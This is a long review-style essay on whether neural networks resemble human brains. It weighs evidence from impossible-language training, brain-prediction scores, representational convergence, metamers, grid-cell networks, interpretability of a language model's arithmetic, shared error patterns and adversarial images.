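Difficulty for people and difficulty for models agree to a similar degree on word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from 10,000 people for each *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a puzzle about making words from a few given letters. The correlation between human difficulty and the models' rate of missed words was between 0.28 and 0.42. Making one family of models larger barely changed the correlation.

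*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined studies in which language models marked pupils' short written answers, and found that questions on which human markers often disagreed were not reliably harder for the models. Human markers disagree when the marking rules are vague, but models can also make mistakes because of children's spelling, which an experienced teacher reads without trouble.

### Languages that people are thought unable to learn

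The similarity and structural explanations both fit networks' success at ordinary language, but tests on artificial languages that people could not learn might distinguish between them. If a network learns such a language as easily as English, it doesn't share the human limit, and it doesn't need to resemble people to succeed at English.

Linguists generally think the rules of human languages depend on phrases, not on counting words. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the "is" that comes after the phrase "the man who is tall", and says "Is the man who is tall happy?" No known language forms questions by, for example, moving the fourth word to the front. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that language models easily learn "impossible" languages, such as ones with word-counting rules, and therefore can't serve as theories of human language.

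Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered a large collection of English text and trained small GPT-2-type networks on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme. In another they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to four words after the verb. The networks learned ordinary English best, and Kallini and colleagues concluded that Chomsky was wrong. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar difference with another set of altered languages.

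The replies of 2025 mostly dispute what the difference means. According to *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Kallini and colleagues' networks learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and the hardest one was a random shuffle. This objection is serious because no learner can predict the next word well when words come in random order, so difficulty with that language doesn't show a human-like limit. A language that orders words by a fixed rule is a better test, because a learner could discover the rule.

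Tim Hunter objected in *Computational Linguistics* that the experiment never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. The ordinary version puts a marker directly after the verb and the impossible version puts it four words later, but neither rule requires knowledge of phrases. The ordinary one may be easier just because its marker is closer to the verb. A fairer comparison would use a language that puts the marker at the end of the phrase that follows the verb.

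*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages by degree of impossibility without a principle for measuring it. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to several real languages and found that networks had some human-like preferences, but not all the real languages were easier for them than the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also argues that language models fail to tell the two apart.

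On balance, these experiments count against a close resemblance between networks and people. Networks seem to learn orderly text more easily, but so would any learner that has to predict what comes next. The evidence about people is also limited. Researchers can't raise a child on an impossible language, so they rely on existing languages and on brain recordings, in which language areas become less active as adults work on impossible structures.

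### A study that could settle the question

Nobody has run the test that Narayanan describes, but it is possible to say roughly what it would need.

The tasks should come from two sources. To sample everyday life, researchers could prompt volunteers through their phones at random moments to write down what they had just been doing, including things as small as recognising a voice or judging a gap in traffic. To sample tasks that people seldom attempt, they could choose two items at random from a public collection of records and make the task to predict one from the other, such as a flight's delay from the weather. The researchers would have to fix the list before they tested any network. No list is entirely neutral, since recognising cats and recognising dogs could count as one task or two. They should therefore also check that the result holds when the tasks are divided differently.

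Human effort needs a better measure than time. People could do each task once normally and once while remembering a string of digits. If remembering the digits hardly affects their performance, the task takes little effort. They could then write down the rule they think they follow, and a programmer could turn it into a program. If the program does much worse than they did, they could not state the rule.

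The hardest part is separating effort from training data, because the things people do without effort, such as talking and recognising faces, are often things they have recorded in huge quantities. One solution is to train new networks on every task with the same number of examples, perhaps 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, and note how many they need to match people. For language models that companies have already trained, researchers would have to estimate the amount of relevant data, D, and fit something like

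success = a − b × effort + c × log D.

If b is clearly above zero, models do better on effortless tasks than the amount of data can explain. If b is close to zero, the apparent advantage of intuitive tasks comes from the data. The sample must include effortless tasks with little data and tasks with plenty of data that people can't do intuitively. For example, smelling whether milk has gone off takes no effort but has left few records. Forecasting the weather ten days ahead has left many records, but nobody can do it by intuition.

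The study would need about 200 tasks to detect a correlation of 0.2 by the usual standards of evidence. It would need roughly twice as many to separate the effects of effort and the amount of data if the two are correlated at 0.7.

Even if neural networks clearly did better on tasks that people find effortless, the cause could be the structure of those tasks, so the researchers should also train decision trees and other learners on the same examples. The results would support the similarity explanation only if the advantage were larger for neural networks than for all the other learners.

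## Are networks and brains alike inside?

A photograph of a cat produces a pattern of activity in the visual cortex of a person looking at it, and a pattern of activity across the units of a network that receives it as input. Each pattern is an internal representation of the photograph. If networks recognise cats easily because they resemble brains, the two patterns should be alike in some way that helps with recognising cats.

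A likeness inside networks and brains would be evidence that the two learners resemble each other, rather than that something in the world affects both, only if it went beyond what the task requires of any good learner. The same is true of a shared bias.

### How to compare a network with a brain

No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers test whether activity in the network predicts activity in the brain. Suppose they record a neuron in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex while the monkey looks at 1,000 photographs. They put the same photographs through a network and note the activity of 500 units in one layer, a₁ to a₅₀₀. Using 800 of the photographs, a program finds the weights w₁ to w₅₀₀ and the constant b that bring

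w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₀₀a₅₀₀ + b

as close as possible to the neuron's firing rate. This formula is called a linear map. The program then uses the same weights to predict the neuron's response to the other 200 photographs, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses.

Neurons respond a little differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers correct for this by dividing the network's correlation by the highest one possible given this variation. If the highest possible correlation is 0.8 and the network reaches 0.6, its corrected score is 0.75. Researchers usually try every layer and report the best layer's score.

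*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* gives typical results for a network trained to classify objects. The corrected correlation was 0.95 for V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, and 0.88 for inferotemporal cortex. The network's earlier layers predicted V4 better and its later layers predicted inferotemporal cortex better, so the network and the brain seem to process pictures in roughly the same order.

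But a high score doesn't require a shared mechanism. On a sunny day, anyone can predict the reading of a quartz watch from a sundial, although the sundial depends on a shadow and the watch on a vibrating crystal. They agree because both track the time of day. Similarly, a network and a neuron may both track how large or furry an object is, but get that information in different ways.

The score can also depend on only part of what a network does. *Representation Biases* warns that networks tend to represent simple features much more strongly than complicated ones. A comparison with a brain might therefore pick up mainly the simple features, even if the network needs the complicated ones to do the task.

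### Better classifiers stopped being better models of the brain

The best early evidence for likeness came from vision. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared many layered networks and found that those better at categorising objects also better predicted the responses of neurons in inferotemporal cortex. A network trained only to classify objects even predicted these responses better than one trained directly to predict them. Nobody had fitted the classifier's own weights to brain data, so training on the task alone had made it somewhat brain-like.

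This result fits both explanations. If recognising objects requires certain representations, any system that learns to do it will acquire them. But the similarity explanation also implies that the best classifiers are the most brain-like, which is no longer true.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted them no better than another with 74.3%. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, which is a small sample, although the researchers recorded responses to many parts of each one. The same trade-off appeared in three other sets of recordings, which used far more pictures.

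*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks' ImageNet accuracy with their scores on Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks predict brain recordings. Scores rose with accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then fell as accuracy rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at labelling ImageNet photographs, was about as good a model of inferotemporal cortex as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

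*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that as networks and datasets grew, the networks' ability to predict neurons' activity levelled off, while their behaviour kept becoming more like that of people and monkeys. Whether this ability fell, as in other studies, or levelled off, networks got better at recognition without becoming more like the visual cortex by this measure.

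To find out why, Linsley and his colleagues had people play a game in which they highlighted the parts of a photograph that helped identify the object. The researchers compared these highlights with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The network that agreed best with people captured about half of the variation in the human highlights, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Those networks relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks.

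A defender of the similarity explanation could reasonably object that the last gains on ImageNet come from tricks like these and aren't really gains in recognition. But the reversal also appeared on harder versions of ImageNet and on one with corrected labels.

Training can restore the likeness. Linsley and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised six networks whenever their maps differed from the human ones. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others. So a network can be good at recognition while using much the same parts of a picture as people, but the most accurate networks were good at recognition without this likeness.

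### Language models and a misleading shortcut

The best-known result on language comes from *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which used 43 models to predict brain activity in people reading or listening to text. GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, did best, and on one of three datasets it accounted for all the variation that was not noise. Since GPT2-XL learned by predicting the next word, Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction also shapes how the brain understands language.

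They also found that untrained models, with random weights, predicted brain activity surprisingly well. This could have been strong evidence for resemblance over a common cause, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so any likeness to a brain must come from its design.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets and found simpler explanations for the results, mostly for the dataset on which GPT2-XL had done best. In that dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains once after each sentence. Earlier studies had chosen the test sentences at random, so the second sentence of a passage might be used to fit the linear map and the third to test it. Scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the sentences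 mean, so anything that identifies a sentence's passage can predict its scan quite well.

Feghhi and colleagues built a set of numbers that held only this information about timing. These numbers predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL. In the dataset's two experiments, they accounted for about 82% and 63% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained.

They then kept whole passages out of the fitting, which removes the shortcut. The untrained GPT2-XL explained no brain activity beyond what sentence length and position in the passage could predict. A model with random weights still carries both, because summing its activity over every token gives a larger total for a longer sentence, and it receives a separate signal for each position. Trained models did better, but most of their success came from length, position and the meanings of individual words. Sentence structure and the meanings of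 words in context added only a little.

So the untrained models are no longer good evidence that transformers are built like brains. Trained models do share something with people who read the same text, but much of it is information about which words are there, which any reader needs.

Later studies have found likenesses that are harder to dismiss as errors of method. *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a language model was given written descriptions of scenes, its activity was a good predictor of brain activity in people who looked at those scenes. The model was not built like a visual cortex, so the likeness must come from the scenes or from the descriptions. But people wrote the descriptions, and people write down what they notice, so part of the likeness may come from human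 habits of attention, passed on through the data.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes beyond correlation by changing the models. It reports training versions of GPT-2 to be worse at predicting the brain activity of people reading from a Harry Potter book. These versions were worse at grammar and other features of language than versions that kept their likeness to the brain. Training a model to predict brain activity better improved its language. This shows that the information shared with the brain is useful, but not why both have it. Removing whatever predicts a reader's brain activity probably removes information about the meaning and structure of the text, which would harm any system that uses language. So the result is compatible with both resemblance and a common cause.

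### Whether networks become alike

If there is a common cause, different networks should also develop similar representations. Pope used a small experiment testing this to argue that powerful minds will not be able to differ much. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much more general claim that networks trained on different data for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as a photograph of a cat and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same cat.

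Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether a vision network and a language model group the same things together. Suppose a program has 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, it finds the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly, and for that photograph's caption, the ten others that the language model represents most similarly. If three of the ten match, the overlap is 0.3. By chance it would be about 0.01, since each item has 999 possible neighbours. The overlap was higher for better language models, but the highest value was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

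In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) examined the similarity measures and questioned how much of the trend is real. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their challenge is that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which are more likely in larger models. For example, if one network has 40 layers and another has 24, there are 960 pairs of layers to compare. The best of 960 chance scores will be well above the average chance score, so a study that reports the best pair gives deeper networks an advantage. A fair test would shuffle the captions, repeat the whole search, and subtract the resulting score from the original one.

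*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models has appeared only with the nearest-neighbour measure. That measure compares which items each model places close together, so two models could score as similar and still disagree about the distances between items that are far apart. This would be a weaker kind of convergence than the original claim suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations tend to agree but objects to the Platonic explanation. It argues that reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, consists of events, and that representations can't converge to events.

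Convergence between networks doesn't show whether they resemble brains, so researchers have to compare the two directly. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) used 224 networks to predict activity in the human visual cortex and compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers did almost equally well, and so did networks with very different training goals. The choice of training pictures made the largest difference. Conwell and colleagues added that many networks scored well despite clear differences between their representations, so the linear map used for the predictions may be too flexible to distinguish them.

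How brain-like a network becomes seems to depend little on its training task, even when that task isn't recognition. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports that convolutional networks became similarly brain-like when trained to estimate spatial properties, such as an object's position.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether networks resemble brains because of a shared design or because of something any system learns from natural images. They broke the activity of many networks into dimensions, each of which is one way the activity can vary from picture to picture. Some dimensions appeared in nearly every network, and others in only one. The widely shared dimensions matched human brain activity best, and reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little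 effect on its similarity to the brain.

This is the clearest result in favour of a common cause. A network's most brain-like dimensions also appeared in networks with other designs, which suggests that its resemblance to the brain doesn't come from its particular design. But every system in the comparison was a neural network, so the shared dimensions could still depend on something that all neural networks have in common with brains, such as learning through many small changes to connections. Ruling that out would require finding the same dimensions in a different kind of learner.

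The small number of dimensions also limits what the brain comparison can show. A network that tells 1,000 categories apart probably needs many more than ten dimensions. If so, much of what it uses for recognition has almost no effect on its brain score.

The best remaining evidence that networks resemble brains comes from untrained vision networks. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* reports that, before training, some designs, notably convolutional ones, predict responses in the visual cortex better than others do. The advantage probably comes from the small detectors that engineers borrowed from the visual cortex, since untrained networks have no experience of the world that could explain it. However, Conwell and colleagues found that hardly any of this advantage was left after training. Feghhi and colleagues' finding about sentence length is also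 a reason to check whether untrained vision networks are tracking something equally simple, such as contrast.

### Pictures that separate networks from people

Ordinary photographs make it hard to tell what a neuron or a network's unit responds to, because many features occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of a fish, and a unit responds to blue water. Fish are usually in water in these photographs, so the unit predicts the neuron well. The neuron would still respond to a photograph of a fish on a plate, but the unit would not.

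In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should stop ranking networks by how well they predict data and should run experiments that change one thing at a time, as psychologists do. They think such experiments show that networks are poor models of human vision. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a follow-up discussion, describes a network that learned to classify objects made of several parts. When experimenters swapped the parts' positions, so that what had been above was now below, people changed their answer but the network didn't. The discussion also argues that journals encourage researchers to neglect controlled experiments, because reviewers prefer studies that find similarities between networks and people.

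Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms*, replied that the faults lie in how networks are trained. Their experiments with human maps support this, since training on the maps made the same designs more brain-like. This defends neural networks as tools for studying the brain, but it doesn't support the claim that ordinary networks succeed because they are already like brains.

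*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to show what a network ignores, using metamers, which are different inputs that a system treats as the same. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to produce a yellow that people can't distinguish from pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the receptors in the eye.

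To make a metamer for a network, Feather and colleagues recorded the activity that a natural picture produced in one layer. They then adjusted the pixels of a noise image until it produced almost the same activity in that layer. Everything the network computes after that layer depends on this activity, so the network gives the new picture the same label. They did the same with speech recordings for networks that process sound.

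If a network discarded the same information as people do, its metamers would look or sound to people like the originals. Metamers made from early layers often did, but those made from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people, even though the network responded to them much as it did to the originals. Changes to the training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the network did.

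Like people, other networks often failed to recognise Feather and colleagues' metamers. So each network is insensitive to some differences that people and other networks detect. The task can't require this insensitivity, because the other networks do the task without it. This is compatible with Chen and Bonner's finding of shared dimensions, because networks learn some of the same dimensions from the world and each also develops its own peculiarities.

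A network's brain score also poorly predicted whether people could recognise its metamers. Two networks can predict the visual cortex's responses to natural photographs about equally well, yet differ greatly in which differences between images they ignore.

### Grid cells that appeared only when researchers built them in

As a rat walks around a room, each grid cell near its hippocampus fires at certain places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Mammals seem to use these cells to keep track of where they are. Several groups had reported that networks developed grid-like units by themselves when trained on path integration, working out a position from a starting point and a record of speed and direction. If so, the task would have led brains and networks to the same unusual solution.

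In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to do this in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide. A network passed if its estimates were off by less than 10 centimetres. *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (Trafton, 2022) reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like activity. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as grid-like even if just one unit qualified, and concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before, so a typical network would be even less likely to develop grid cells.

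Whether grid-like units appeared depended on the form of the network's output. They did not appear when the output was two coordinates, or a distance and an angle. They appeared when the output units imitated place cells, which fire at particular locations, but only if each unit had a single location and a carefully chosen pattern of response around it. Real place cells can fire at many locations, and the areas where they fire vary in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units these properties, the networks still learned the task, but without developing grid-like units.

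Even the successful networks lacked an important property of real grid cells. An animal has several groups of these cells, each with a pattern about 1.4 times as large as the last. The networks' patterns were nearly always one size, which the researchers' settings determined.

Yet networks of this kind had earned an almost perfect brain score in an earlier paper, which found that they predicted activity in a mouse's brain nearly as well as the activity of other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the networks scored well because their activity varied in many independent ways. A linear map can fit more kinds of brain response when it has more independent patterns to combine. They found that networks with more varied activity had higher scores, and two other groups found the same in monkey vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but if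 their explanation is right, some brain scores measure how varied a network's activity is more than how closely it resembles a brain's.

The study is evidence against the similarity explanation and against the idea that a task determines how a good learner represents it. Most networks learned path integration without grid cells, the brain's solution, so whatever makes the task easy to learn doesn't depend on them.

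### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Brain scores treat a network's activity as a whole. Researchers can also trace the steps a network takes to reach one answer and compare them with a person's. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024.

Most units in a language model take part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the first with 30 million "features". Many features are active only for one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. The researchers traced which features affected which others as the model answered "36+59=" without writing any working. They found two paths that ran side by side:

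- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gave "near 92".
- The other path worked out only the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gave "ends in 5".

The model then combined the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so it is the answer. In this simplified form, the method works whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum.

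A child at school learns to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and only then add 3, 5 and 1. The model's two paths run in parallel, which suits a network with a fixed number of layers and many units in each.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. This is a problem for Cannell's argument that training on human text partly copies human minds, because the model had copied the human description of the method but used a different method to add.

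The model's addition has two marks of an intuitive task, since it is quick and the model's account of the rule is wrong. But that doesn't make it human-like, because many people do the same sum deliberately and can describe their steps.

The evidence for the last-digit path is fairly strong, because Lindsey and colleagues also interfered with it. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal, which it could work out by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. But their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model did.

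The study favours neither resemblance nor a common cause. The rules of arithmetic allow both methods, so they can't explain why the model uses one and a schoolchild the other. Both methods use a memorised table of single-digit sums, but that table appears all over the model's training text and would be useful to any system that adds. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers could look inside the model but had to infer the human method from what people learn at school and say they do. Nobody can yet trace a sum through a person's neurons, and people who believe they are carrying the 1 may be estimating as well.

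## Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

If a person and a network each label 95% of a set of photographs correctly, they must both be right on at least 90% of them, even if they never get the same photograph wrong. Mistakes are more informative than correct answers, because two accurate systems need not fail on the same photographs.

Shared mistakes don't prove that two systems recognise objects in the same way, though we would expect them if the systems did. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares recognition to sorting, where two programs can use different methods and still put every list in the same order.

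### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos and colleagues use a measure called error consistency, which is the agreement between two systems beyond what chance would produce. Two systems agree on a photograph if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they make their mistakes independently, the share of photographs on which they agree is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

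Error consistency, κ, compares this with the agreement that researchers actually observe:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

It is 0 if two systems agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same photographs.

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 photographs correctly. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. The table shows a case where they agree on 84.

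| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Person wrong** | 8 | 12 |

Error consistency is then (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The person and the network share 12 mistakes, three times as many as chance would produce.

When a network and a person are equally accurate, an error consistency of 0.5 means that the network behaves as if it copied the person's result, right or wrong, on half of the photographs and answered the rest independently. Klein and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

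Error consistency is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If the network got 95 of 100 photographs right and the person 80, they could agree on at most 85, and error consistency couldn't exceed 0.35. A network can therefore score lower just by becoming more accurate than people. The measure also ignores what the wrong answers are. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

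### Cats with elephant skin

A network could learn to recognise cats by their outline or by their fur, and ordinary photographs show both.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed each picture to people for a fraction of a second and also gave it to several convolutional networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. This shows a preference for texture that people don't share, though calling the elephant-skinned cat an elephant isn't exactly a mistake, since the picture has no right answer.

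This preference came largely from the training data. The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained another ResNet-50 on the repainted images. That network chose the shape 81% of the time. ResNet-50's design therefore doesn't force it to rely on texture, but a network can do well on ordinary ImageNet photographs without making much use of overall shape.

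*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflicting pictures exaggerated the difference between networks and people. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave the networks more texture than shape to detect. Some textures also contained pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

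Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away much of the texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that the network relies mainly on small pieces of shape, which the shuffling breaks up. A ResNet-50 trained by more modern methods kept 62% when the squares were shuffled.

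The disagreement is about what the older network relied on. In both experiments, it relied on something quite different from what people rely on, and training the same design differently made it much more like people.

### Larger models came closer

In 2020, networks and people shared barely more mistakes than expected by chance. On the conflicting pictures, Geirhos and colleagues found an average error consistency of 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops and a design modelled on the visual system, also scored 0.07 with people. It was among the best networks at predicting brain recordings, but it made much the same mistakes as ResNet-50, with an error consistency of 0.71 between the two.

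The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The highest agreement, 0.79, was between a network with 18 layers and one with 121. The networks all had a convolutional design and had all trained on ImageNet, so either the design or the data could be responsible.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, but still made different mistakes from people. The difference often shrank when models were trained on ten to a thousand times as many pictures.

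*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives results on these pictures for larger models. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, OpenCLIP learned from about two billion captioned pictures from the web, and Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape choices | Accuracy |
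|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures shown to OpenCLIP, without retraining it, its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The people had seen sharp pictures, but only for 200 milliseconds, and human vision loses much of the fine detail in such a short glimpse. Imagen loses fine detail too, because it shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it. Other researchers had suggested that Imagen was more human-like because it had learned to generate pictures, but this loss of detail may also explain the similarity.

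So more than half of the gap between OpenCLIP and people disappeared when the network received roughly the information that people had. But blurring also lowered the network's accuracy to exactly the human level, which makes a higher error consistency possible. The figure of 0.37 may therefore overstate how similarly the network and people recognised objects.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 results and confirmed the gap between people and networks, but many of the differences between networks were small enough to be due to chance. Even with 400 pictures, the margin of error can span about 0.2 from end to end.

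### The measurements of 2026

Researchers have also made harder tests for models trained on web images. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on one of these tests.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorted altered pictures by how much harder people found them than ordinary ones. No model agreed with people about which pictures were difficult nearly as well as people agreed with each other. On moderately difficult pictures, though, several models came close to people in the wrong labels they chose. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like. When pictures were so distorted that people could only guess, one person's mistakes hardly matched another's, so these pictures can't show whether a network makes mistakes like people's.

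A few leading models have since reached the human level of error consistency on one test. Athreya and Malladi's *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) asked 45 models to name the objects in 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already named. The average error consistency between two people was 0.49. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.49 and 0.59. Thirty other models were also more accurate than people, but their mistakes were less like people's.

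Newer models did not always match people's mistakes more closely. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.33 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.39, both lower than Opus 4.6, although both were slightly more accurate. With only 80 silhouettes, part of that drop could be chance.

The likeness was also limited to the silhouette task. Athreya and Malladi gave the models photographs of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Opus 4.6, whose mistakes on silhouettes were the most human-like, made the same choice as most people 40% of the time. Always choosing the object in the same position would have scored 39%. If the silhouette result reflected a general resemblance to human vision, Opus 4.6 should have done better.

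### Tiny changes that fool a network

Adversarial examples appear to be the clearest case of a mistake that people would never make. Training calculates how to change each of a network's weights. Someone with access to the network can use the same calculation to find how to change each pixel of an elephant photograph to raise the network's score for "clock".

The changes can be tiny because there are so many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that changing any one of them by 2 moves the score for "clock" up or down by 0.0002. If every change is chosen to push the score up, it rises by 30, whereas random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.08, so random noise of the same strength would hardly affect the network.

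*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people are immune to such changes. The researchers showed people two versions of a picture, each altered to push a network towards a different label, and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. Neither looked anything like a cat, so people felt they were guessing. Yet they picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2.

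A defender of the similarity explanation can conclude that these changes are not meaningless noise that only a machine would respond to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* adds that people can often predict how a machine will label an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. But people can predict a machine's mistake without making it themselves. For example, a person who sees only yellow and black stripes might correctly guess that a machine would answer "school bus".

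*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts further doubt on those predictions. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from image to image, and that some of the agreement came from educated guesses based on colour and the few labels available. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. These objections don't apply directly to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, because its changes to the images were too small for people to base a guess on.

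The effect is much weaker in people than in networks. An altered photograph of an elephant can make a network confidently answer "clock", while a person still sees an elephant and leans only very slightly towards "clock" when forced to choose. Veerabadran and colleagues think the shared sensitivity probably comes from statistical patterns in natural images that affect both people and networks, not from the details of a network's design. If they are right, the experiment is evidence that these errors have a common cause in people and networks.

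### Believable conclusions and probable sentences

Language models make some mistakes that psychologists know well from people. Consider two arguments:

- All birds have lungs. All sparrows have lungs. Therefore all sparrows are birds.
- All birds have lungs. All cats have lungs. Therefore all cats are birds.

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is true than if an argument of the same form has a false conclusion. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2024) compared people with several language models on three kinds of logic problem. Both the people and the models did better when the logically correct answer was also the believable one.

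People and the large models were less alike on one of the problems, the Wason task, which asks which cards someone must turn over to check whether a rule holds. People did much worse than the models and made different mistakes.

Cannell argues from distillation that training on human text partly copies human minds. If so, models could have learned the belief effect from people's bad arguments. But they might have learned it even if every argument in their training text had been valid. People write "sparrows are birds" far more often than "cats are birds", so a model that has learned which sentences are likely may favour the true conclusion whatever the premises.

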